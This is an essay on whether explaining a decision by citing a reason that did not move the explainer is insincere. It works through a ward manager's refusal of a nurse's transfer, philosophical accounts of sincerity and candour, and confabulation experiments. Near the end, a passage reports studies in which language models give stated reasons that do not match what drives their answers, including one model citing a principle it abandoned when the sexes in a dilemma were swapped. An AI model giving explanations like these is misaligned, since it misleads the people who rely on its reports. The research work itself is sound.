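# Whether sincerity loses its value if explanations may cite reasons that were not the explainer's own

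## Reasons, explanations and sincerity

People with power over others often have to explain how they used it. A manager tells an employee why he will not get the post, and a court tells the losing party why it lost. Listeners usually assume that the reason they hear is the one that produced the decision, but sometimes the explainer decided on other grounds and then found a respectable reason to support the result. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether that is a fault. On one permissive view, an explanation is acceptable as long as it gives a good reason, even if that reason played no part in the explainer's thinking. Critics object that no explanation would then count as insincere. The dispute draws on the philosophy of action, work on lying and assertion, political philosophy, and a debate among lawyers about how frank judges have to be.

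Suppose Ruth runs a hospital ward, and Daniel, a nurse there, asks to transfer to another ward. Ruth refuses, citing a rule that no ward may release a nurse while it is below minimum staffing. The rule exists, applies to Daniel, and leaves Ruth no discretion. The versions of this example differ only in what went on in Ruth's mind.

1. The rule moved her. She looked it up, saw that it forbade the transfer, and refused for that reason.
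2. Dislike of Daniel moved her. She also believes that the rule is sufficient to justify the refusal, and she cites it.
3. Dislike moved her, and she believes, wrongly, that the rule does not apply to Daniel. She cites it anyway because she expects him to accept it.
4. Dislike moved her, but she thinks that the rule did.
5. She tells Daniel that she had a private reason, which she keeps to herself, and adds that the rule forbids the transfer anyway.

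In the first four versions Daniel hears exactly the same words: "No, the staffing rule forbids it."

### Kinds of reason

In all five versions the rule is a normative reason, which is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or decision, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that a person acted on, and "the explainer's own reason" will mean this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One normative reason for the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. If a corrupt Chancellor introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity still counts in favour of the tax but is not her motivating reason. Jonathan Dancy, whom the entry quotes, thinks that "normative" and "motivating" mark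 two questions about reasons (does this favour the act? did it motivate the agent?) and not two kinds of reason. One consideration can answer both questions, as the rule does when it motivates Ruth.

A person can also have a good reason, know that she has it, and act on a different one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who hoovers early in the morning. She may believe she has two reasons, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but act on only one. Nobody could work out which from a list of the reasons she accepts. This point is central to Donald Davidson's argument that motivating reasons are causes, since a causal link would distinguish the reason she acted on from the one she merely had. Ruth is in the same position when she acts out of dislike but believes the rule is a sufficient reason. She would defend the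 rule as a reason if questioned, even though she did not act on it.

"Dislike moved her" is, strictly, shorthand. On the encyclopedia's account, an emotion is not a motivating reason, because it is not a consideration in the light of which anyone acts. Othello's jealousy helps to explain why he kills Desdemona, but his motivating reason is the supposed fact that she has been unfaithful. Ruth's motivating reason would then have to be some thought behind the dislike, for instance that Daniel once complained about her and that a refusal would be a way to get back at him. If there were no such thought, and the dislike affected her the way a bad night's sleep might, her refusal would have a cause, but she would have no motivating reason to disclose.

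A reason can justify an act without explaining why someone did it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2009) gives the example of Lancelot, who doesn't care about the rainforest but supports a campaign to save it because he wants to impress Guinevere. If the campaign is worthwhile, there are excellent reasons for what Lancelot does, but none of them explains why he does it. Similarly, whenever dislike moved Ruth, the rule justifies her refusal but does not explain it. The entry adds that people cannot always tell what explains their own acts. A vain man may choose a particular shop because it has a mirror, without being aware that this is why. Ruth resembles him in the version where she thinks she refused because of the rule but actually refused out of dislike. Psychologists call this confabulation, giving a false account of one's own reasons while believing it,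 and have studied it in experiments.

Judging an act also differs from judging the agent. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* describes a host who serves his guests a cake that he has no way of knowing is poisoned. Serving it was wrong, but he has an excuse. Ruth's case, when she acts from dislike, is roughly the reverse. Refusing was right under the rule, but she deserves little credit for it. So we can know that the refusal was correct, and that Daniel should not have had his transfer, without yet knowing whether Ruth treated him properly.

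### Sincerity and candour

Schwartzman (2008) argues in *Judicial Sincerity* that judges should believe the reasons they publish, and defines a speaker as sincere in saying something if and only if she intends to say it and believes it. She is insincere only if she intends to say something she does not believe. On this definition, a slip is neither sincere nor insincere. If Ruth means to name the staffing rule but names the leave policy by mistake, she has said something she does not believe, but she has misspoken rather than been insincere.

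The definition does not depend on whether a statement is true. In the version where Ruth thinks the rule does not apply to Daniel, she is insincere in saying "the staffing rule forbids it", even though the sentence is true.

The definition is hard to apply to the other versions because it is not obvious what *p* is. "No, the staffing rule forbids it" can mean that the rule forbids the transfer, and it can also mean that this is why Ruth refused. She makes the first claim insincerely only where she thinks the rule does not apply. She makes the second insincerely there too, and also where she knows that dislike moved her but believes the rule was sufficient reason to refuse. Where she wrongly thinks the rule moved her, both claims are sincere, but the one about herself is false. Where she mentions a private reason, she deliberately avoids making the claim about herself. Much of the dispute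 over sincere explanations is arguably about whether explaining a decision by citing a rule also makes a claim about the explainer. Schwartzman's definition cannot settle that, since we must know what someone has said before we can apply it.

People can also be wrong about their own minds. On the orthodox view, defended by the philosopher John Searle and others, a speech act is sincere if and only if the speaker has the state of mind it expresses. Eriksson (2009), in *Straight talk*, tests this view with two cases. Michael mistakenly believes that he likes cherries, and says that he does. Sara likes vanilla ice cream but believes that she dislikes it, and she professes to love it so that the guards will let her into a factory whose production she wants to stop. The orthodox view implies that Sara is sincere and Michael is not, which seems backwards.

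In *Sincerity and Expressivism*, Ridge (2006) proposes instead that speakers are sincere if and only if they believe they are in the state of mind they take their words to express. Michael then counts as sincere and Sara does not. The proposal also covers people who misjudge what their words express. In another of Eriksson's cases, Elvis feels shame but no regret and says "sorry", thinking that the word expresses shame. Ridge's proposal makes him sincere. Eriksson does not treat any of this as decisive. He thinks intuitions about Michael and Sara differ because the word "sincerity" covers several conceptions. The one he develops stresses the speaker's intention to inform her listener, and sometimes also requires that she be justified in presenting herself as she does. By that standard, Ruth might do badly even when she honestly credits the rule, if she had grounds to suspect her own motive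 and never examined it.

That version of Ruth is sincere even without Ridge's refinement. She is wrong about what moved her, but she really does believe that the rule moved her, so she meets Schwartzman's plain definition. The refinement matters when speakers are wrong about what they believe. Suppose Ruth says that the rule is sufficient to justify the refusal, and thinks she believes this, but has let several friends transfer in breach of the same rule. Perhaps she does not really believe that the rule is sufficient. On Ridge's account she is still sincere, because sincerity depends on what speakers believe they believe. Schwartzman accepts the point in a footnote but sets it aside, saying that his argument about judges does not depend on it.

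He also sets apart an older ideal of sincerity as single-mindedness, which he takes from a 1971 essay by Stuart Hampshire. A person is sincere in this sense only if she believes something without reservation, confusion or inner conflict. Ruth might wonder whether the people who drafted the rule had nurses like Daniel in mind, and conclude on balance that they did. She would then not be single-minded about the rule, but she could still say sincerely that it applies. From here on, sincerity means a match between what a person says and what she believes, however firmly or wholly she believes it.

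None of this covers what a speaker leaves out. Schwartzman discusses omissions under the term "candour", and he finds two meanings of it in the legal literature. In the weaker sense, a judge is candid if he gives enough information to avoid knowingly misleading others about the decision. In the stronger sense, he is candid only if he discloses everything he believes relevant to it.

Even the weaker sense of candour requires more than sincerity, as an old story about St Athanasius shows. His persecutors, rowing towards him on a river, asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he replied, and rowed past. He believed what he said, so he was sincere by Schwartzman's definition, but he was not candid in either sense. To separate the two senses, Schwartzman imagines a judge on a panel of three who thinks that either of two legal grounds would be enough to decide the case. His colleagues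 reject the one he prefers, so he writes a unanimous opinion on the other and does not mention his preference. The opinion misleads nobody about the ground for the court's judgment, so he is candid in the weaker sense, but not in the stronger, because he has withheld something he thinks relevant.

When Ruth tells Daniel that she had a private reason, she is in much the same position as this judge. Daniel knows there is something he has not heard, so she has not misled him, though she has not been fully open either. When she knows that dislike moved her and cites only the rule, which she believes sufficient, she is closer to Athanasius, at least if she expects Daniel to conclude that the rule was why she refused. The comparison with the judge fails here because the court as a body did rest its judgment on the published ground, whereas Ruth's refusal was hers alone and came from dislike. When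 she wrongly thinks that the rule moved her, she is candid in both senses, because both definitions of candour depend on what the speaker knows or believes, but Daniel still ends up with a false belief about why she refused.

### Three standards

People who argue about whether an explainer may cite a reason that was not her own tend to have one of three tests in mind. The labels this report gives them are not established terms.

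Under the *own-reasons standard*, an explanation is sincere only if it cites a reason that the explainer takes to have moved them. Under the *belief standard*, it is sincere if the explainer believes the cited reason is sufficient to justify the decision, even if that reason did not move them. "Sufficient" can be used in Schwartzman's sense, which requires that the reason be able to establish that the decision is correct, but not that it be the best reason available. An explanation passes the *externalist standard* if the cited reason in fact supports the decision, regardless of what moved the explainer or what they believe about the reason.

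| What happened | Own-reasons | Belief | Externalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The rule moved her | passes | passes | passes |
| 2. Dislike moved her; she believes the rule sufficient | fails | passes | passes |
| 3. Dislike moved her; she believes the rule does not apply | fails | fails | passes |
| 4. Dislike moved her; she thinks the rule did | passes | passes | passes |
| 5. She admits to a private reason and adds that the rule forbids the transfer | fails | passes | passes |

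The belief column is based on the assumption that Ruth considers the rule a sufficient reason whenever she attributes her decision to it or tells Daniel that it settles the matter. This assumption is natural but may not always hold, since people sometimes act on reasons they consider too weak.

The own-reasons standard has an awkward result in the case of the private reason. Ruth cites no reason that she takes to have moved her, so she fails the standard as written. Yet she believes everything she tells Daniel, and it would be strange to call her insincere. A defender of the standard could reply that it applies only to explanations, and that Ruth declined to explain her refusal and offered a justification instead.

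The externalist column is uniform because the rule forbids the transfer in every version, but other explanations could fail the externalist standard. Suppose that the hospital had repealed the rule the week before without telling Ruth, and that she refused because of the rule and said so. Her explanation would pass the own-reasons and belief standards and fail the externalist one. Or suppose that she had told Daniel she was retaliating for his complaint, knowing that this was no justification. That explanation would meet only the own-reasons standard. The externalist standard tests the reason cited, so facts about Ruth's mind do not affect the result. Some philosophers would deny that the rule is a reason for Ruth in the version where she thinks it does not apply. They hold, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that a fact can be a reason for a person only if it falls within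 her knowledge or reasonable belief. The externalist standard needs the more objective notion of a reason, on which the rule counts against the transfer regardless of what Ruth believes about it.

The name could also cause confusion with Bernard Williams's dispute over internal and external reasons, which is about whether a consideration can be a reason for someone even if no sound deliberation from her existing motivations would lead her to act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) makes clear that this dispute concerns normative reasons. It is therefore about which reasons people have, not which of them an explainer may cite.

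## Why an explanation might have to cite the explainer's own reasons

Ruth violates the own-reasons standard even though she has told Daniel nothing false about the staffing rule. She acted out of dislike, and she knows it, but the rule does forbid the transfer, and she believes that it does. If her explanation is insincere, it must misrepresent something other than the rule, and a defender of the standard has to say what that is.

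### What "because" does

One answer starts from two uses of the word "because" that Freitag (2024) distinguishes in *Reasons and 'because'*. In the explanatory use, a speaker claims that one fact explains another. Freitag imagines Mary, who has just attended a lecture on neurophysiology, saying that she is going to London because her "XYZ-neurons" have fired. She is offering a hypothesis about herself, as she might about anyone else. In the reason-giving use, Mary says that she is going to London because John is there. Freitag argues that she is then showing what her plan is based on, not offering a hypothesis.

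"I'm going because my neurons fired" and "I'm going because John is there" have the same grammar, so he needs tests to tell them apart. The first test is to add "probably". The neuron sentence still makes sense, but the sentence about John now sounds as if Mary had found herself at the station, ticket in hand, and wondered how she got there. The second test is what happens when she changes her mind. If Mary learns that her neurons did not fire, she keeps the plan and looks for a better explanation. If she learns that the friend who saw John on Piccadilly had mistaken someone else for him, she gives up the plan, because it rested on her belief that John was there. The plan also weakens if she becomes less sure of that belief. If she learns only that John has a double, she may still want to go, but she will put up with less trouble to get there.

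Freitag tentatively proposes that Mary expresses an intention to go and a belief that John is in London, and uses "because" to express that the intention rests on the belief. She does not assert that it does, and she need not be thinking about her own mind. Freitag uses this analysis in a dispute about whether motivating reasons are facts or beliefs; he thinks they are beliefs. Ruth's case does not require settling that dispute. The question is whether her refusal rests on the rule, or on her belief about the rule if reasons are beliefs.

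Ruth's reply, "No, the staffing rule forbids it", does not include "because". Freitag thinks his analysis essentially covers such replies too, because when Mary answers "Why are you going?" with "John is there", the context makes it clear that she is giving a reason. So "No" expresses Ruth's decision, the rest expresses her belief about the rule, and in context she presents the decision as resting on the belief. She has made the decision and holds the belief, but the decision does not rest on the belief. She can misrepresent that connection even when every fact she states about the hospital is true.

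Ruth's actual reason affects what Daniel can expect from her. If she had refused because of the rule, she would reconsider on learning that two new nurses start on Monday, bringing the ward up to minimum staffing. Because she refused out of dislike, she is more likely to look for another rule. Daniel takes her at her word, so he may spend his week persuading a friend to join the ward.

Freitag describes a case very like hers. Mary is going to London because she thinks that Joan is there. She also believes, correctly, that John is there, but she doesn't care about him. Freitag says that Mary cannot sincerely give John's presence as her reason, since her belief about John, though real, does not ground her plan. The own-reasons standard requires this verdict, although Freitag makes the point only in passing and assumes for most of the paper that speakers are sincere.

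The tense makes a difference. Freitag classes past-tense statements such as "I went to London because John was there" as explanations. If Daniel asks again a week later and Ruth says "I refused because of the rule", she is plainly insincere, because she is asserting something about her past decision that she believes to be false.

However, an explanation can be true without citing anyone's reason. In Freitag's story, John got a friend to tell Mary that Joan was in town. It is true that Mary is going to London because John is there, but his being there is no part of her reason. Or suppose that Ruth refused because she dislikes Daniel, and she dislikes him because he once reported her for breaking the staffing rule. She could truthfully say that she refused "because of the staffing rule", but Daniel would think the rule was her reason. On Freitag's account, such a claim conveys something about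 her reason only by implicature, meaning that he infers it from the context.

According to Freitag, many philosophers reject this picture of reason-giving, or at least assume a different one. These philosophers hold that people who give a reason assert a relation between a fact and what they are doing, but the philosophers describe that relation differently. The difference matters for Ruth, who believes that the rule counts in favour of refusing but not that it motivated her.

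Freitag's change-of-mind test is evidence against both versions. Someone who had merely reported what counted in favour of a trip would, on learning that the reason they cited was false, revise the report but keep packing. The test is convincing for Mary but less obviously so for a manager, who may cite a rule to show that a refusal is correct without meaning to say how she reached it. Defenders of the belief standard rely on this possibility.

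### Whether sincerity covers a cited reason

Even if Ruth presents her refusal as resting on the rule, it doesn't follow that this is a matter of sincerity. Most accounts of sincerity are about stated beliefs. Chan and Kahane (2020) report in *The Trouble with Being Sincere* that until recently the dominant view was that an assertion is insincere if and only if the speaker does not believe it, though they think the matter is less straightforward.

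Searle's orthodox condition is broader, since it requires speakers to have whatever state of mind they express. In the passage that Eriksson quotes, asserting expresses a belief, promising expresses an intention, and thanking expresses gratitude. Explaining a decision is not one of Searle's examples. If Ruth's explanation is just an assertion about the rule, she meets the condition because she believes the assertion.

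But the same words can express different states of mind. "I'll be there on Friday" can be a prediction, which requires a belief, or a promise, which requires an intention. Similarly, "the staffing rule forbids it" can be a remark about the rulebook or Ruth's reason for refusing. A natural addition to Searle's scheme would be that someone who offers a consideration as her reason is sincere only if she decided on that basis.

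With that addition, Searle's condition covers cited reasons, but it is stricter than the own-reasons standard. It requires the speaker to actually be in the relevant state, so Ruth would be insincere when she wrongly thinks that the rule moved her. Freitag's remark about Mary has the same consequence. The own-reasons standard requires only that explainers cite what they *believe* moved them, so it needs a different account of sincerity.

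Moran (2005) argues in *Problems of Sincerity* that sincerity matters for more than letting us see what a speaker believes. If that were all, mind-reading would do just as well, or better, as it does for the souls Plotinus imagines, which have left their bodies and no longer need to speak because they can see each other's thoughts. A man's gratitude may be obvious from his face, and we may still want him to say thank you, because in saying it he owns up to the gratitude and addresses it to us. In the same way, a speaker who tells us something does more than supply evidence of what she believes. She takes responsibility for giving us a reason to believe what she says, and for clarifying and defending it if we ask.

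Moran ties sincerity to what people take themselves to believe, because they can vouch only for what they are aware of. His account is about beliefs, but it extends fairly easily to reasons. Ruth can vouch for the rule by showing Daniel the text, counting the nurses on the ward and answering his objections, but she cannot honestly vouch for it as the basis of her decision. By presenting it as the basis, she invites Daniel to argue about the rule, though nothing he says about it will bear on why she refused him.

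A critic of the own-reasons standard can also cite Moran, who points out that a speaker's own beliefs are irrelevant in a formal debate, or when one person guides another through a proof, because the reasons are supposed to convince by themselves. Perhaps Ruth is likewise pointing Daniel to a rule he can read for himself. This is a fair description of her claim that the rule forbids the transfer. But Daniel cannot look up what she based her decision on, and has to take her word for it. The comparison with a proof therefore helps Ruth only if her answer made no claim about her own reasons.

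Moran and Eriksson disagree about a related example. In an oral examination, a student outlines the causes of the American Civil War as his lecturer presented them, with little about slavery, although he is not convinced by that account. Moran says that the student speaks insincerely but isn't trying to deceive anybody. Eriksson replies that the question of sincerity hardly arises, because neither the student nor the teacher supposes that the student is telling the teacher his own views. If Eriksson is right, the own-reasons standard applies only where listeners take an explanation to be informative about the explainer. Ruth's answer would be like the student's if every manager in the hospital wrote "staffing rule" on every refusal and every nurse knew it, but nothing in the example suggests that Daniel understands her answer this way.

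Eriksson sets out four conceptions of sincerity and thinks each has its uses. The orthodox one is Searle's. Ridge's agrees with Moran's, and it counts Ruth as insincere if she takes her words to present the rule as the basis of her refusal. A third, which Eriksson finds in Bernard Williams, treats sincerity at its most basic as openness or lack of inhibition. Ruth falls short of this standard too, since she thinks of Daniel's complaint and then says something more respectable. But this conception is a poor test for explanations of official decisions, because people often draft them carefully. Eriksson himself says that sincere speech is not always spontaneous.

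His own conception, sincerity as a communicative virtue, has four conditions. A speaker must

- (a) believe that she is in the state of mind that she believes her words express,
- (b) want her listener to come to believe this on the basis of what she says,
- (c) not want her listener to infer that she is in some state she thinks she is not in, and
- (d) be properly justified in expressing the state.

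Ruth violates condition (c) if she wants Daniel to conclude that she refused because of the rule, whether her words express this or merely suggest it. Of the four conceptions, this one covers a cited reason most easily. As written, though, she would not violate condition (c) if she foresaw Daniel's mistake but didn't care whether he made it. Eriksson's commentary sets a stricter standard, that a communicatively virtuous speaker should aim to avoid words that will lead others to such conclusions.

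### Insincere thoughts

In all these accounts, insincerity is a mismatch between what people say and what they think, or think they think. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in "On Being in Good Faith" that a thought can be insincere too. The piece, probably a talk from the late 1950s or early 1960s, is in her essay collection *Faith in a Hard Ground* (2008).

In *Sincerity in Thought*, Teichmann (2022) approaches Anscombe's idea through an example. A babysitter brings her Rottweiler to work and leaves it with the baby while she goes out to buy cigarettes. The dog injures the baby, which she did not intend and may not have foreseen. When someone asks why she left the dog there, she says she assumed it would stay still for the short time she was at the shop.

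She may not be lying, since she may not know that her answer is false or dubious. On Anscombe's view, the answer can still be insincere because it expresses an insincere thought. Not knowing is sometimes an excuse, but here she is to blame for it. In one possible version of the story, she never considered the dog at all. The assumption occurred to her when she had to explain herself, and she accepted it without examining it closely.

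The own-reasons standard, as it stands, has difficulty with explainers who avoid finding out what their reasons were. Suppose that Ruth felt a flash of resentment when Daniel's request arrived, avoided thinking about it, and decided that she was just applying the rule. She believes she acted because of the rule, so she meets the standard, even though she took care not to find out otherwise. Eriksson's condition (d) is meant for cases like this. His example is David, a sex addict who has repeatedly promised his wife that he will stop sleeping with other women and has broken the promise every time. David believes that he intends to stop, but Eriksson doubts that the latest promise is sincere, because David has no good grounds for that belief. If David had just come back from treatment, the same promise might be sincere. Defenders of the own-reasons standard could similarly require explainers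 to form their view of their own reasons in good faith. That requirement would not address honest mistakes, which are common enough to need separate treatment.

The babysitter example also supports the standard in another way. Even if it would have been reasonable to expect the dog to lie still for five minutes, that excuses her only if she actually expected it. It would not be enough for her to say, "I never thought about the dog, but here is an assumption that would have made it all right to leave him." An excuse has to cite what the person had in mind, but a justification may not have to. The rule justifies Ruth's refusal regardless of what she was thinking. So the babysitter example is good evidence that an explainer's own reasons matter when we are judging the explainer, and weaker evidence that they matter when we only want to know whether the decision was correct. Daniel might reasonably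 want to judge both the explainer and the decision.

### The argument, and two test cases

The case for the own-reasons standard can now be put as an argument with three premises.

1. People who explain a decision by citing a reason present the decision as resting on that reason.
2. To present a decision as resting on a reason is to express something about one's own mind, beyond the belief that the reason is a good one.
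3. Speakers who express something about their own minds are sincere only if they take it to be so.
4. Therefore, people who explain a decision by citing a reason are sincere only if they take the decision to rest on that reason.

The argument is valid, so an opponent has to reject a premise. Premise 3 comes from Ridge and Moran. Someone who prefers the orthodox view would replace "they take it to be so" with "it is so", but that wouldn't help Ruth when she knows that dislike moved her.

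Premise 2 comes from Freitag, but it does not quite fit premise 3. Freitag thinks that Mary can give a reason without having any belief about what her plan rests on, so she might be sincere and still fail premise 3. A defender could weaken premise 3 to say that speakers are insincere only if they believe the reason they give is not their own. Ruth would still fail, because she knows that her refusal rests on something else.

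Premise 1 is the most open to objection. It is plausible when somebody has asked "Why did you decide that?", but much less so if "explaining a decision" can mean just showing that it was right. If premise 1 is true, Ruth is insincere even though she believes what she says about the rule, because she presents her refusal as based on the rule and knows that it is not.

The argument does not apply to St Athanasius, who told his pursuers that the traitor Athanasius was "not far away". Philosophers unanimously treat this as a case of misleading without lying, according to PhilPapers' *lying vs misleading*, a page in an online index of philosophy. But Athanasius wasn't giving a reason for anything. His pursuers were mistaken about who was in the boat, whereas Daniel's false belief is about the thing Ruth's answer seems to explain.

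The story would be closer to Ruth's if the pursuers had asked Athanasius why he was on the river and he had said, "There's a market today." Suppose there was a market, he knew about it, and it would have been a good reason to be on the river, but he was in fact rowing to save his life. This reply seems nearer to a lie than the one in the story, although both are true statements that he believes. Premise 1 would explain the difference.

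### Whether the fault is only a lack of candour

Schwartzman's distinction between sincerity and candour suggests the objection that the own-reasons standard is really a standard of candour, not sincerity. Ruth believes what she told Daniel, that the rule forbids the transfer, but she left out her dislike of him. What people leave out is a matter of candour, so she was sincere but not candid.

Omission cannot be the whole problem, however, because Ruth could have left out her dislike without giving Daniel a false account. She could have said only "No", or said that she had a private reason and kept it to herself. In the present case, she offered him a different reason instead.

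Suppose instead that both the rule and her dislike moved Ruth, that either would have been enough, and that she mentions only the rule. This case really is just a lack of candour. The reason she gives is one of her own, so she passes the own-reasons standard. She has still held something back, and if Daniel concludes that there was nothing else, she may have misled him too.

The objector can reply that candour in the weaker sense forbids knowingly misleading people, and that Ruth does this when she mentions only the rule and not her dislike. Whether this is a separate fault from insincerity depends partly on her wording. It would be contradictory to say "I'm refusing because the rule forbids it, but that isn't why I'm refusing." It would be odd, but consistent, to say "The rule forbids it, but that isn't why I'm refusing", and Ruth says something close to this when she admits to a private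 reason. So if she says "because", or is answering a "Why not?" from Daniel, she has plausibly made an insincere claim about her own reason. If she volunteers the remark about the rule, the objection is stronger, because she has perhaps only let Daniel draw a false conclusion, as Athanasius did with his pursuers.

Letting someone draw a false conclusion is not insincere by Schwartzman's definition, but it can be by Eriksson's, because he added condition (c) to deal with Athanasius. Eriksson suggests that the orthodox conception suits the theory of speech acts and that his own suits praise and blame. Ruth's critics are blaming her, so they have some claim to use his. But then Athanasius would be insincere too, and the fault in Ruth's explanation would be that it misleads people about her, which has nothing in particular to do with reasons.

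## Explainers who do not know their own reasons

Under the own-reasons standard, Ruth should cite the reasons she believes moved her. That advice is useful only if she can tell what moved her. She cannot in version 4 of her case, where she refuses out of dislike but honestly credits the rule.

If explainers were rarely wrong about their own reasons, a defender of the standard could treat these cases as honest mistakes. Critics think such mistakes are common, which creates a problem for either version of the standard. If explainers need only cite the reasons they believe moved them, they will often be wrong, and listeners will learn little about the decision from their sincerity. Requiring that the cited reasons actually moved them would make explainers insincere because of mistakes they could not have avoided.

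### Stockings and photographs

The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson took up that question in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which reviewed earlier research and added several small experiments. In one, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When asked directly whether position could have made a difference, virtually everyone denied it.

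The researchers found this effect by accident, after trying and failing to influence people with the smell of the garments. It also appeared when 378 people judged four different nightgowns. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why it happened, but suggested that shoppers may habitually look around before they choose, which would favour whatever they see last.

Another of their experiments is closer to Ruth's case. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and autocratic in the other, but his accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the warm version found these features attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students strongly denied that their overall opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold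 version even claimed the reverse, that these features had made them like him less. Ruth's dislike of Daniel might similarly make the rule look decisive to her, while she believes she is just reading it.

People also gave credit to things that had no detectable effect. Students read a harrowing scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with a passage describing a baby's messy crib and some without it. The passage made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, but 86 per cent of the students who had read it said it had increased the impact. When the other students were shown the passage, they predicted much the same effect. Perhaps both groups were relying on a general idea of what makes writing moving.

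Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in these studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the subjects' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Others may have been right that something else mattered more. Position may have been necessary for their choice but not enough to produce it. We also cannot say that position decided any particular shopper's choice, because some people would presumably have picked the right-most pair anyway.

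Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) avoided that last problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the person's reasons. Three times per participant, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Even counting those who reported it in an interview afterwards, they detected no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Detection improved somewhat when participants had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar.

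Most participants therefore went on to explain choices they had not made. Three raters, who did not know which photographs had been swapped, found these explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some cited features that only the substituted face had. If someone picks a blonde woman and then says he chose her for her dark hair, he cannot be reporting his real reason. Other explanations still fitted the original choice. One participant, for example, praised the woman's smile while holding a photograph of a woman who looked solemn. Many explanations could not be classified because they were general enough to fit either face.

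This is good evidence that ordinary people sometimes confabulate, but weaker evidence about how often, because in daily life nobody secretly swaps the results of our decisions. Johansson and colleagues mention a "radical reading" on which confabulation is normal and accurate reporting needs proof, but their experiment does not establish it.

### How the findings have held up

Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the photograph experiment had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were afraid to mention it. The effect has also appeared outside judgments of faces. *Choice Blindness* (2006), a Lund University dissertation, reports experiments on the taste and smell of two consumer goods in which participants detected no more than a third of the swaps. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall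 and colleagues (2024) found that participants confidently rejected an outcome they had wanted if they had reached it through an incorrect action. All of this work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, so it is weaker evidence than independent replications would be.

The stocking study became famous but did not start a research programme. Hall, Johansson and colleagues replied to critics in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006). They called the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but said that nobody was continuing its experimental work, and offered their own method as a remedy.

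*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the main recent evidence that people can know their own reasons. In three of its studies, each with about 300 participants, people made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that varied on nine attributes, such as the size of a home or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers used statistical models to estimate the weights that best fitted the choices, and compared these with the reports. The correlation between the two, averaged across participants, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

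Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes, and 0.52 for films. Participants were less accurate about *how* they had turned the weights into a choice, for instance whether they had used a shortcut such as looking only at the most important attribute. Morris and colleagues also showed the choices to observers and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The participants did better than the observers, which suggests that they had some access to their own decisions and were not just inferring the weights from their choices.

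These results are difficult to compare with the earlier ones. Participants reported on attributes that the researchers had listed for them, so an unlisted influence, like the position of the stockings, would not have shown up as an error in their reports. They also had no obvious motive to deceive themselves, whereas Ruth has a strong motive to believe that she acted on the rule and not out of spite. So I would not expect her to be as accurate about her reasons with Daniel as the participants were about theirs with kitchens. But the results count against the claim that sincere reports of reasons are usually worthless. Many decisions at work consist of weighing listed considerations, and people may know quite well how they weighed them.

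Researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models, which readily give reasons for their answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two respects. Predictor models saw a tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, with and without its explanation. The score measured how much of the possible improvement in accuracy the explanation provided. If accuracy rose from 70 to 79 per cent, for example, the explanation provided 9 of a possible 30 points, a score of 30 per cent. The models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. But for 5 to 15 per cent of explanations, all five predictor models guessed wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than swerve into four women, citing a principle of not taking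 active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

An explanation can help with prediction without revealing what produced the answer. When Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer, the scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so most of the benefit did not depend on a model explaining itself. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons more directly. When a small open model gave a missing fact, such as a date of death, as its reason for rejecting an option, Rastogi added the fact to the option's description and repeated the question. Three models switched to that option more often than after an irrelevant addition, with an odds ratio of 3.57, but another three showed no reliable effect. The position paper *From Plausible to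 Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection.

### Causes and reasons

The philosopher Constantine Sandis objects that studies like the stocking experiment confuse the causes of a choice with the chooser's reasons. Suppose the position of the right-most pair made it look better to a shopper, and she picked it because she thought it was better. Its position helps explain her choice, but she did not count it in the pair's favour. If she says "I thought it was the best quality", she correctly states her motivating reason, even though the thought was false and she does not know where it came from.

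*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related complaint about the same experiment. It argues that sceptics test whether people can introspect the psychological causes of a decision process, when they should ask about the process itself. A shopper might know how she compared the stockings but not what made one pair appeal to her.

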